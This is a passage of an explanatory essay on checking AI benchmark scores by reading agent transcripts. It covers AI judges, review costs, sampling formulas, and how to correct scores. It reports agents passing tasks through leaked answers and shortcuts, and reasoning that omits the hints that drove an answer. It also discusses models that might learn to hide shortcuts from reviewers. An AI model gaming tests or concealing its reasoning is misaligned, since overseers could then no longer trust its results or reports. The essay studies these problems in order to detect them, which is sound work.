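GreAIter's results also depended on the model. In a sample with 30 mistakes, GPT-4 and GPT-4o missed none, while Claude Opus and Mistral Large 2, given the same instructions, missed five each. When GPT-4 graded 20 submissions six times, the intraclass correlation was 0.80, and all the disagreements were about mistakes that did not exist.

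All of these models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at reading code, but they can still lack information about the assignment. The AI reviewer at Bar-Ilan University deducted points for a flaw in the staff's own file. Like GPT-5.4 with CORE-Bench's missing packages, it reported a real problem but attributed it to the wrong party. Instructions that said which files the student wrote might have prevented the mistake.

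### Judging research proposals

Some judgements would remain difficult even with complete information. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

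Two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals initially preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident preferences. For the benchmark, they kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with 60%, and the other models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

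Bias caused part of the models' difficulty. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure is comparable with the overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Accuracy that far below the 50% expected by chance suggests that the model was consistently applying the wrong standard. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

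The task is hard for people too. Misreading a proposal caused 17% of the researchers' disagreements, which rereading can resolve. But 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Nothing in the proposal could resolve those disagreements. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers rather than research success, so a model that correctly predicted which projects would succeed could still score badly if the researchers had not predicted this.

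Refusals are at the other extreme, because the evidence is usually in the transcript and a short definition covers most cases. Judging tool failures requires knowing what the benchmark's designers intended, even though these failures look as factual as refusals. An evaluator can often supply that knowledge in the scanner's instructions, but instructions can't settle a disagreement about which research is worth doing.

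### Who checks the judge?

An AI judge adds a second automatic judgement that could be wrong, and checking it with another model would only repeat the problem. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. The refusal scanner supports their argument, but the tool-failure results show that even narrow questions can be hard to judge.

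The chain of judges can end with people. A scanner can cite the transcript step that led to each flag, so a person can check that step and reject the flag if it is wrong. Missed faults are harder to deal with because nobody knows where to look for them. To estimate how many faults the scanner missed, someone has to read a sample of unflagged transcripts, and that reader will overlook some faults too.

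Adding a second AI judge helped less than it would have if the two judges' misses were independent. With miss rates of 30% and 58%, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 would then have caught 83% of cases of access to answers between them (1 − 0.30 × 0.58), but they caught 75%. The uncertainty is large, but the gap suggests that they tended to miss the same runs. Dubois and colleagues also warn that AI judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so a scanner may be too lenient towards models similar to itself.

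The objection is strongest when evaluators let a scanner change scores without human review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passing runs are false passes because the agent used a leaked answer. If the evaluators cancel every pass that GPT-5.4 flags, they remove 35 false passes and 152 genuine ones, and miss the other 15 false passes. That leaves 167 runs scored wrongly, up from 50. Cancelling flagged passes reduces errors only if more than half the flags are right. At the measured error rates, false passes would have to make up more than about 19% of all passes with GPT-5.4, or 11% with Sonnet 4.6. If a person confirms each flag first, the 152 genuine passes can stand, and the number of wrongly scored runs falls from 50 to about 15.

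## How much inspection is enough, and what does it cost?

Having a person confirm every flag protects a score from a scanner's mistakes, but the reading costs money. How much an evaluator needs to read depends on that cost and on how precise the conclusion has to be.

### The price of a reading

Messer and colleagues paid each of their 28 graders £280, in line with their university's hourly rate for teaching assistants. The fee covered marking 40 Java programs and an interview of about half an hour, so each grader cost slightly less than £7 per program. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, reliable marks on correctness require 16 graders per program, which would cost about £112.

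Published costs for AI evaluations mostly cover the runs. The roughly $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues report for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid for the computing behind 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run, and not for anyone to read them. The time that people need is easier to find than their fees. The 11.4 minutes that Remote Labor Index evaluators spent on a project and the hour or more that GDPval's experts spent on a comparison give a plausible range, although neither group was reading transcripts. The table assumes that a reviewer costs $50 an hour:

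| Item | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One agent run | $1.84 | Leaderboard average |
| One AI reading of a run | $0.14 | 115,000 tokens at $1.25 per million |
| One human reading of 11.4 minutes | $9.50 | Assumed $50 an hour |
| One human reading of an hour | $50 | Assumed $50 an hour |

The AI figure uses the leaderboard's total of 2.5 billion tokens and the 2025 price of GPT-5, which did the judging. It leaves out the judge's own output, which would add to the cost. However, agent software resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and a judge needs to read that text only once.

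Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis costs less than additional runs. On these figures, AI readings do cost less, but one human reading costs as much as 5 to 27 average runs. Human readings are relatively cheaper when runs are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and a hundred hour-long human readings would have cost only a quarter as much. High prices also led them to run most evaluations just once, without error bars, so readings do compete with runs for money.

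Their own human checking was modest. An AI judge scanned 2,184 transcripts, and people then checked 116 flagged runs across three rubrics. Between 87% and 100% of those flags were right, depending on the rubric. They did not estimate how many cases the judge missed.

### Judging every run or only the total

Schools faced a similar problem when they considered replacing multiple-choice questions with hands-on tests. *The Cost of Science Performance Assessments in Large-Scale Testing Programs* (Stecher and Klein, 1997) used a field trial with more than 2,000 fifth- and sixth-graders to estimate the cost of developing, running and scoring hands-on science tests. These cost about three times as much as open-ended writing tests, partly because of the equipment. Using cheaper equipment and having classroom teachers run the tests could cut the cost by up to half, but might produce worse data.

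The comparison with multiple choice depends on what the score is for. FairTest's *Costs, Values and Uses of Performance Assessment*, an advocacy group's summary of the same study, reports that a class period of hands-on testing would cost about 20 times as much as multiple choice if each pupil's score needed a reliability of at least 0.80. For a classroom or school average, however, the two kinds of test were almost equally reliable for the same testing time. Errors in individual scores largely cancel out in an average, so a state that only wants to compare schools can give the expensive tasks to a sample of pupils.

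An evaluator can check a benchmark score, such as a claim that a system solves 60% of tasks, by reading a sample of the runs. But if the claim is about a single run, such as whether an agent found a particular security flaw by itself, someone has to read that run, however long it is.

The price also depends on who does the reading. Education Week (2010) reported an estimate that a state test with more essays and practical tasks would cost $55.67 per student. This could fall to $10 if, among other savings, the state joined 30 or more others and used teachers instead of vendors to score. Part of that saving may come only from moving the work to people whom schools already pay.

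### Ten million answers in Texas

Texas combines machine scoring with human checks on a very large scale. Its school tests, known as STAAR, ask for short written answers and essays. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 9.7 million responses in reading and language arts. A scoring engine gave every response a score, and the state then sent about 28% of them to people, for one of three reasons:

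- The response was part of a random sample of about 10%.
- The engine had low confidence in its score.
- The response was unusual, for example because it contained many words the engine didn't know.

The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and theirs was final. For the other 72%, the engine's score stood.

When the system began, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported an expected saving of $15 million to $20 million a year. The Austin Chronicle later reported a net saving of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024, when the agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the roughly 15,000 it had hired the year before. The two figures may use different baselines. Dividing $9.8 million by the 7 million responses that only the engine scored gives a saving of $1.40 per response, but the true saving per response is lower because the $9.8 million also covers other subjects.

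Reading the low-confidence responses corrects individual scores where the engine is most likely to be wrong, but it would be a poor way to measure the engine's overall accuracy. The engine performed badly on those responses, yet it met all the agency's standards on the random sample. Reading a random sample measures accuracy fairly, but most of the readings are of responses that the engine scored well. An AI evaluator who uses a scanner needs both kinds of reading for the same reasons.

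Texas takes a random sample of nearly a million responses, about 40,000 for each of 24 questions. It also uses the sample to retrain the engine and to check the engine's accuracy for different groups of students. Most evaluators will have to use far smaller samples.

### How many transcripts can rule out a common fault?

Suppose that a share p of all transcripts contain a certain fault, such as access to the answer, and that a reviewer notices the fault in a share s of the transcripts that contain it. The chance of finding it in one randomly chosen transcript is sp, and the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − sp)ⁿ. If an evaluator reads n transcripts and finds no fault, they can rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%:

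n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp)

For p = 0.05 and s = 0.8, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.96), or 73.4, so 74 transcripts are enough. These are the results for other values, rounded up:

| Fault rate to rule out | Reviewer notices every fault | Notices 80% | Notices 50% | Notices 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 | 119 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 | 1,197 |

Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 transcripts for human reviewers and about 120 for scanners, which matches the 5% row if people detect 80% of faults and scanners detect 50%. For a 2.5% rate, they list 199 transcripts for a scanner and 99 for a perfect reviewer, but the formula gives 239 and 119. Their figures are correct for a 3% rate. The 50% assumption is too high for some scanners, since GPT-5.4 detected only about a quarter of unclear answer formats.

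The required sample size barely depends on the total number of runs. Seventy-four transcripts are enough for a benchmark with 10,000 runs if the evaluator picks them at random and faults occur independently. Faults are often not independent, because many belong to a task and appear in every run of it. If an evaluator has five runs on each of 50 tasks, reading all five runs of 15 tasks gives closer to 15 independent observations than 75. Reading one run of each task would be much better. If three of the 50 tasks had a fault that showed in every run, a reviewer who read one run of each task and noticed 80% of faults would have only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of missing all three.

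Some faults affect every run, and reading a few transcripts can catch them before an evaluator has paid for the whole evaluation. With p = 1 and s = 0.5, the formula gives five transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 on tau-Bench runs with leaked test questions. Reading five transcripts early might have saved most of that money, but only if the reader had thought to compare the agent's worked examples with the test. A reader who didn't know the test questions would miss the leak no matter how many transcripts they read.

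The formula also assumes that someone confirms each suspected fault before counting it. If false alarms counted, even a sample from a benchmark with no faults would usually appear to have some.

Even if reviewers find no faults in 74 transcripts, the true rate could still be 4%, or 40 runs in 1,000. Mohl and colleagues suggest reading about 200 transcripts to estimate how common faults are. If the true rate is below 10%, the margin of error is then less than 5 percentage points either way. Measuring how many faults a scanner misses takes the most reading because it requires about 100 confirmed faults. If 10% of transcripts have one, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts. That costs about $9,500 at $9.50 per transcript. At $50 per transcript it costs about $50,000, which is more than the cost of all the leaderboard's runs.

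Some conclusions don't require an estimate of how often a behavior occurs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases may be enough to establish whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. The evaluator then mainly needs to avoid missing cases, and can tolerate a scanner that raises many false alarms because people can check them quickly.

### Correcting a score from a sample

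Dallas's school district asked the state to rescore over 5,000 tests, and human scorers raised the scores of about a third of them, according to The Austin Chronicle. The district chose which tests to send, presumably ones it expected to gain from, so this doesn't show that the scoring engine marked a third of all Texas students too low.

Reviewing only the runs that a scanner has flagged creates the same bias. Take an evaluation with 1,000 runs, 600 of which passed, so the score is 60%. A scanner flags 90 of the passes as possible false passes and leaves 510 unflagged. The evaluator has time to read 120 transcripts, and picks 60 at random from each group:

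| | Flagged passes | Unflagged passes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 | 510 |
| Read | 60 | 60 |
| Found to be false | 45 (75%) | 3 (5%) |
| Estimated false passes in the group | 67.5 | 25.5 |

The estimated total is 67.5 + 25.5 = 93 false passes. That leaves 507 sound ones, for a corrected score of 50.7%.

You can also get this result by weighting each transcript by the number of runs it stands for. Each flagged transcript stands for 90/60 = 1.5 runs and each unflagged one for 510/60 = 8.5, so the total is 45 × 1.5 + 3 × 8.5 = 93. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because a run that was less likely to be read gets a larger weight. Mohl and colleagues used it in their study, aiming to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark.

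Simpler calculations from the same readings can be badly wrong:

| Calculation | False passes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the flagged group's 75% to all passes | 450 | 15.0% |
| Pool the 120 readings without weights (48 false, or 40%) | 240 | 36.0% |
| Correct the flagged group and ignore the rest | 67.5 | 53.3% |
| Weight both groups | 93 | 50.7% |

Ignoring the unflagged passes does the least harm here, but only because the scanner was fairly good. The evaluator could not know that without the 60 readings of unflagged passes.

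### How precise is the corrected score?

For each group, the standard error of the estimated number of false passes is

SE = N × √[ r(1 − r)/n × (1 − n/N) ]

where N is the size of the group, n the number read, and r the share found to be false. The last factor shrinks the error as the evaluator reads more of the group, and it reaches zero when they have read everything. The standard error is about 3 runs for the flagged group and 13.5 for the unflagged group. Squaring, adding and taking the root gives about 14 runs for the total, or 1.4 percentage points on the score.

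Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, because each false pass found there represents 8.5 runs. If the reviewer had found two or four instead of three, the estimate would have been 84.5 or 101.5. With so few cases, the usual margin of two standard errors is only approximate. An exact 95% interval for 3 out of 60 extends from about 1% to 14%, or about 5 to 71 false passes among the unflagged runs.

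An evaluator with time to read 30 more transcripts can reduce the standard error more by reading unflagged passes than by finishing the flagged group. If the unflagged passes turned out to be false at the same rate as before, the standard error would fall from about 14 runs to 11. Finishing the flagged group would lower it only to 13.5. Flagged runs are still the better choice for someone who wants to find faults to repair, since three in four readings there turn up a false pass.

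The scanner's flags reduce the amount of reading needed, even though most of the uncertainty comes from outside the flagged passes. If the evaluator had ignored the flags and read 120 of the 600 passes at random, the standard error would have been about 18 runs. Matching the two-group design's precision would have taken about 175 random readings.

All of this assumes the reviewers judge correctly, and the standard error doesn't account for their mistakes. If they catch only 80% of false passes and never reject a sound one, the true number of false passes is 93/0.8, or about 116, and the score should be 48.4%.

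The correction also doesn't account for false fails, because nobody has read any of the 400 failed runs. Suppose the evaluator reads 60 of them and finds six that failed because of a broken tool or a faulty check. That suggests 40 false fails in total. If all 40 should have passed, the score rises from 50.7% to 54.7%, which reverses more than 40% of the earlier correction. An evaluator who has no time to read failures should present 50.7% as a score corrected for false passes only.

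### Review, more tasks or a better test?

An evaluator can spend the next hour on reading, on adding tasks or on repairing the test. More tasks reduce random error, the luck of which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. If each of the 1,000 runs was on a different task, the random error in the 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The false passes add a bias of 9.3 points, which more tasks of the same kind would not reduce. Combining the two (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error:

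| Next step | Random error | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Add 1,000 tasks | 1.1 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Read 120 transcripts as above | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

Review adds a little random error because the correction is an estimate, but it removes the much larger bias if the reviewers are accurate. The 120 readings take about 23 hours at 11.4 minutes each and cost $1,140. The extra runs would cost $1,840, and someone would also have to write 1,000 tasks.

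Close reading helps less when the benchmark is already sound. With a bias of only 0.5 points, the typical error would start at 1.6 points. Removing all of the bias would reduce it to 1.5, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 1.2. Close reading is therefore more useful than adding tasks on a benchmark with many false results, but not on one with very few. Evaluators usually don't know which kind they have until they have read some transcripts, so it makes sense to read a small sample first.

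Repairing the test has an advantage over both because it also helps everyone who uses the benchmark later. Suppose that 70 of the 93 false passes came from answer files left in the task folders. Deleting the files and rerunning the affected tasks might take an afternoon and cost about $184 for 100 runs. The remaining 23 false passes would inflate the score by only 2.3 points. Reviewing 120 transcripts for each of ten systems would take 228 hours, and the files would still be there when an eleventh system was tested.

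Dropping faulty tasks takes less work than repairing them, but it leaves fewer tasks to average over. Kirgis and colleagues needed no new runs when they set aside half of tau-Bench Airline's 50 tasks. But halving the number of tasks raises the random error in the average score by about 41% if the remaining tasks vary as much as the original ones did.

Texas uses human readings to fix its scoring engine as well as to correct individual scores. The state compares the engine's scores with human ones every day during the test period. If they diverge too far, it told The Austin Chronicle, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected response. Correcting only the scores of responses that people had read would leave the same error in the others.

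Evaluators can check an AI benchmark efficiently by reading a few transcripts, fixing the faults they find, rerunning the affected tasks, and then reading a fresh sample of transcripts. The fresh sample matters because a fix can introduce a new fault, and an agent that can no longer copy the answer may find another shortcut.

The size of that last sample should depend on the decision. If two systems are 20 points apart and reviewers have checked both equally, even a rough correction is usually enough to tell which is better. To show that false passes distort the 60% score by less than its random error of 1.5 points, the evaluator has to rule out 15 false passes among the 600 passes, a rate of 2.5%. A reviewer who notices 80% of false passes would need to read 149 passes without finding one. After that, the next hour is probably better spent adding tasks than reading more passes.

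## When does inspection mislead, and how do models differ from students?

Correcting a score for false passes assumes that some successes shouldn't count, which many people would reject. An employer who needs a bug fixed rarely cares how the programmer thought of the fix. An agent that finds a quicker solution than the evaluator had in mind has arguably shown more ability.

### "A win is a win"

Kirgis and colleagues discuss this objection under the slogan "a win is a win". The objection is that evaluators should not prescribe a method, and that anyone worried about safety or reliability can write a separate test for it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment, because a benchmark result is useful as a prediction only if the agent would still succeed after a small change in its software, its surroundings or the model.

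The objection is right for claims about the product alone, such as whether a theorem is true. The agent that read the two CORE-Bench plot labels in the plotting script gave a user who only wanted those labels what they needed. But Kirgis and colleagues are right about claims of ability, such as whether that agent can reproduce a paper.

They go further, though, and say that finding out whether a success would survive a change requires analysing behaviour across transcripts. That seems too strong, because an evaluator could test this directly by changing the task, running the agent again and looking only at the new score. Reading the transcripts mainly helps the evaluator choose what to change. An evaluator who has seen the agent open the plotting script knows to remove the labels from it. Otherwise, they might just rename a folder and leave the shortcut intact.

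### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

A transcript contains two kinds of evidence. The software around the model records its actions, such as the files it opened, and the model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning, in which something in the prompt drives the answer directly and bypasses the written steps, which may still look plausible.

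Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning would acknowledge the hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, led models to use hints more, they still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

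Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with hints towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as influential and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

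DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different standards. The last of these can matter a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, had a second system classify the same cases, using keywords first and a panel of three AI judges for the rest:

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
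|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got it through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models nearly always mentioned the professor. Sonnet 4 applied a stricter test, whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, and classified only about half the cases that way. A model can write that a professor favours B, then argue for B from the chemistry alone. If reviewers disagree about such a transcript, one may be checking whether the model mentioned the professor and another whether its reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

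The low rate in the first row may also be partly an artefact, because a model can switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. The weakest of Young's hints, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches to that answer in 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches happened by chance, and the model mentioned the hint in none of them, the rate among the remaining 464 would be 50%, not 35.5%.

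These hints pointed to wrong answers, but evaluators looking for false passes worry about leaks of correct ones. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, written reasoning is least likely to reveal the leaks that raise scores.

What a reviewer finds also depends on which part of the transcript they read. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its reasoning and none of its final answers.

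### Reasoning that comes after the decision

A model may also have settled on an answer before it writes out the steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They compared the probes with an AI monitor given only the text.

On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the beginning, well before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and from its text at almost the same pace. The measured gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where 0 means no difference in pace. For GPT-OSS-120B, it narrowed only from 0.435 to 0.227. Written reasoning is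 therefore a better guide on questions that are hard for the model. But Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models' answers were predictable earlier, so reading transcripts from a fixed benchmark may become less informative as models improve.

Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which step mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured each step's effect by rerunning the model 50 times from before the step and 50 times from after it. In one geometry problem, two steps looked like similar self-checks. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

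Du and colleagues found that AI judges that saw only the text picked out important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model to pick out these steps helped mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which makes it less useful for finding false passes, since those end in a right answer. The study used small models and mathematics problems, so larger systems may differ.

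People can also be wrong about why they made a decision. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper might accurately report comparing the fabrics without knowing why the right-hand pair seemed better.

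The same distinction applies to a model, whose reasoning could list steps it really used but omit what decided the answer. The model's account has one advantage over the shoppers' explanations: it can affect the answer, because it comes first and forms part of the input from which the model produces the answer. The shoppers explained themselves after choosing, so their explanations can't have affected the choice.

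### A secret key that nobody looked up

Recall is hard to detect because it requires no action. In CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 forged a login cookie using the "known" secret key for D-Tale, a program for viewing data in a web browser. Mohl and colleagues left open whether this was a violation or fair use of public knowledge, and their scanners' results were equally inconclusive.

Knowing the default keys of popular programs would make a human security tester better at the job, so it could count as skill in the agent too. But the agent may have remembered a published attack on this particular flaw, and the transcript would look the same if it had. In that case, the run is weak evidence of how the agent would attack an unfamiliar program.

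Shao and colleagues reached a firmer verdict on a similar case, judging an agent's full marks misleading. The agent had to discover an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. It submitted a published solution with 60 comparisons, and its transcript contained no search for one. This verdict is compatible with the doubt about D-Tale because the sorting task required discovery, while an attacker may reasonably use whatever they already know.

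*BenchMarker* (2026) makes a similar distinction for multiple-choice tests, using a check borrowed from educators. It searches the web for each question and counts it as contaminated if a nearly identical one appears, but not if a page merely contains the knowledge needed to answer it. By analogy, a model could fairly remember D-Tale's key from its source code, but not from a walkthrough of the exercise. Applying that rule requires knowing where the model learned the key, and outsiders usually can't examine its training data.

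Indirect tests for contamination give widely different estimates. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) puts contamination of MMLU at 13.8% by web search and 72.5% by probing how models respond to the questions. The first figure is probably too low, since public search engines don't cover everything in the training data. The second may be too high, because models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence of this and of the opposite error, in which a brief later round of training hid contamination from the tests.

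For coding tasks, a reviewer can compare the agent's solution with the developers' own. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this and found too little overlap for word-for-word copying, but notes that this doesn't rule out memorisation. An agent could remember the idea behind a fix and write different code. Cutting off internet access doesn't rule out memorisation either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges that its own safeguards stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, but that the agent may already have learned it in training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that detection can reveal a problem but can never prove there isn't one.

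### Fresh and altered questions

Teachers avoid much of this trouble by writing questions that their students haven't seen. A model can't have memorised the answer to a new question either. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes a change in the score difficult to interpret. They also don't stay new for long once they are online. Altering an old question changes the difficulty less than writing a new one does.

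*Reveree* (2026) used this method on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The researchers took exercises from a collection called NYU-CTF that each model had already solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the models again:

| Model | Drop after renaming | Drop after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
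| Codex | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 points | 25.0 points |

The models still solved most of the tasks they had solved before the changes, so they were not relying only on the familiar wording. The drops may also overstate the effect of the changes. A model that solves a task in four runs out of five would lose 20 points on a second attempt at the tasks it had just solved, even with no changes. The samples were probably small too, since these percentages match losses of one task in 13, three in 16 and six in 20.

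However, a small drop in performance after exercises are altered does not rule out memorization. On picoCTF, a second collection, models could recall some answers from the descriptions alone, yet the alterations hardly changed how far they got, because renaming an exercise does little to stop a model from using a solution it remembers.

A large drop in scores can have innocent causes. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models on TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system should behave, after replacing meaningful names with random ones. Much of the drop came from faulty grading. The check required names such as "Octvcq" that the task description never gave, so a correct answer could fail. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to work with.

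To separate memory from difficulty, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different halves of the tasks. Each task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other. Suppose these were the results:

| | Original task | Renamed task | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the task | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Copy that never saw it | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Memory can't explain the second copy's drop, so about 15 points of the first copy's 30-point drop would be due to memory and the rest to grading or difficulty. An evaluator with access only to a finished commercial model can't run this experiment, but can at least grade the renamed tasks by behaviour and ignore the names, as *ALIAS* also did.

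Evaluators need to inspect outputs on altered tests too. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised the text of mathematics competition questions in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's outputs showed that it had refused most of the questions that involved manipulating symbols. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that it depended heavily on familiar wording.

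The same approach might answer the D-Tale question. An evaluator could change the secret key in a copy of the program and run the agent again. If the agent tried the old key, failed and then found the new one, it would have demonstrated the skill, regardless of what it remembered. If it gave up on this task and on several others altered in the same way, recall would be the more likely explanation for its earlier passes.

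### Bias in the reviewer

A reviewer who knows that a run passed may judge doubtful steps more leniently. METR's maintainers knew that the patches they reviewed had passed some tests, which could have had this effect. Kirgis and colleagues guarded against it when they looked for faulty tasks in tau-Bench Airline. Their AI judges saw the instructions, the transcript, the submission and the answer key, but not whether the benchmark had marked the submission correct.

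Polish is harder to hide, and reviewers may not notice its influence. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the friendly version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the others found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Telling reviewers to ignore neat formatting is therefore unlikely to be enough. Where formatting isn't part of the task, removing it before they read the work would be safer.

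Reviewers can also mistake an unfamiliar method for a wrong one. The physics instructors could fill in the gaps in a terse solution because they recognised the equations, and they would probably have filled in fewer gaps in a valid but unusual argument. One safeguard is to require reviewers who reject a solution to identify a false step or an input on which the program fails.

Inspection also disadvantages models that write openly about what they are doing. Mohl and colleagues noticed that their scanners flagged runs more often when the agent tried to get around a task than when it attempted the task in good faith, even though the scanners were meant to detect flaws in the benchmark. Suppose two models each take a shortcut in 10% of their runs, and reviewers can detect it only from the written reasoning. If one model acknowledges 90% of its shortcuts and the other 40%, roughly the range in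 Young's study, reviewers will find shortcuts in 9% of the first model's runs and 4% of the second's. After correction, the more open model would have a lower score for the same behaviour.

### Where the comparison with students fails

An evaluator can return a model to the same starting point as often as the budget allows and change one detail at a time, but a teacher can't make a student forget a question and try it again. Du and colleagues' 50 reruns from every step would be impossible with a person. The evaluator also has a record of every action the agent took, while a teacher usually sees only what the student handed in.

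Carefully inspecting a model's work is more valuable than inspecting a single student's, because the findings can apply to every copy of the model. But they can become outdated as soon as a company updates the model, sometimes under the same name. The new version may not solve a problem the way the old one did.

Experience with many earlier students helps teachers interpret what they see. In the Finnish studies, most kinds of wrong answer about a student's own program were associated with weaker results elsewhere in the course. Evaluators can't assume the same relationship holds for models. A student who explains a sorting program well has probably worked with sorting programs, while a model may have learned the explanation from textbooks without being able to repair the program. Similarly, a student who knows D-Tale's secret key has probably used D-Tale, but a model may know the key from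 its training data without having used D-Tale.

Evaluators could test these signs before relying on them. They could ask a model about its own solutions, then alter the tasks and check whether it does better on the ones it had explained correctly. If it doesn't, its explanations are poor evidence of ability, even if they would impress an examiner, and evaluators can learn more by giving it new problems, as with Benny.

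Developers already use AI judges to grade individual reasoning steps and train models on the grades, so a model may have learned to produce the kind of text reviewers approve of. Such training can change how a model describes its work without changing how it does the work. Students also prepare for examiners, but learning to explain a program usually involves learning how it works.

Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 20 of 100 runs and mentions half of them in its reasoning. Reviewers who rely on that reasoning find 10. If developers then train the model against those findings, it may stop taking shortcuts, or it may only stop mentioning them. The reviewers would find none in either case, although the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 20. To tell the two outcomes apart, evaluators need checks that were not used in training. They can use altered tasks if developers keep those tasks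 out of training, because an agent that relies on a memorized answer key will fail when the key no longer works, however good its reasoning looks.
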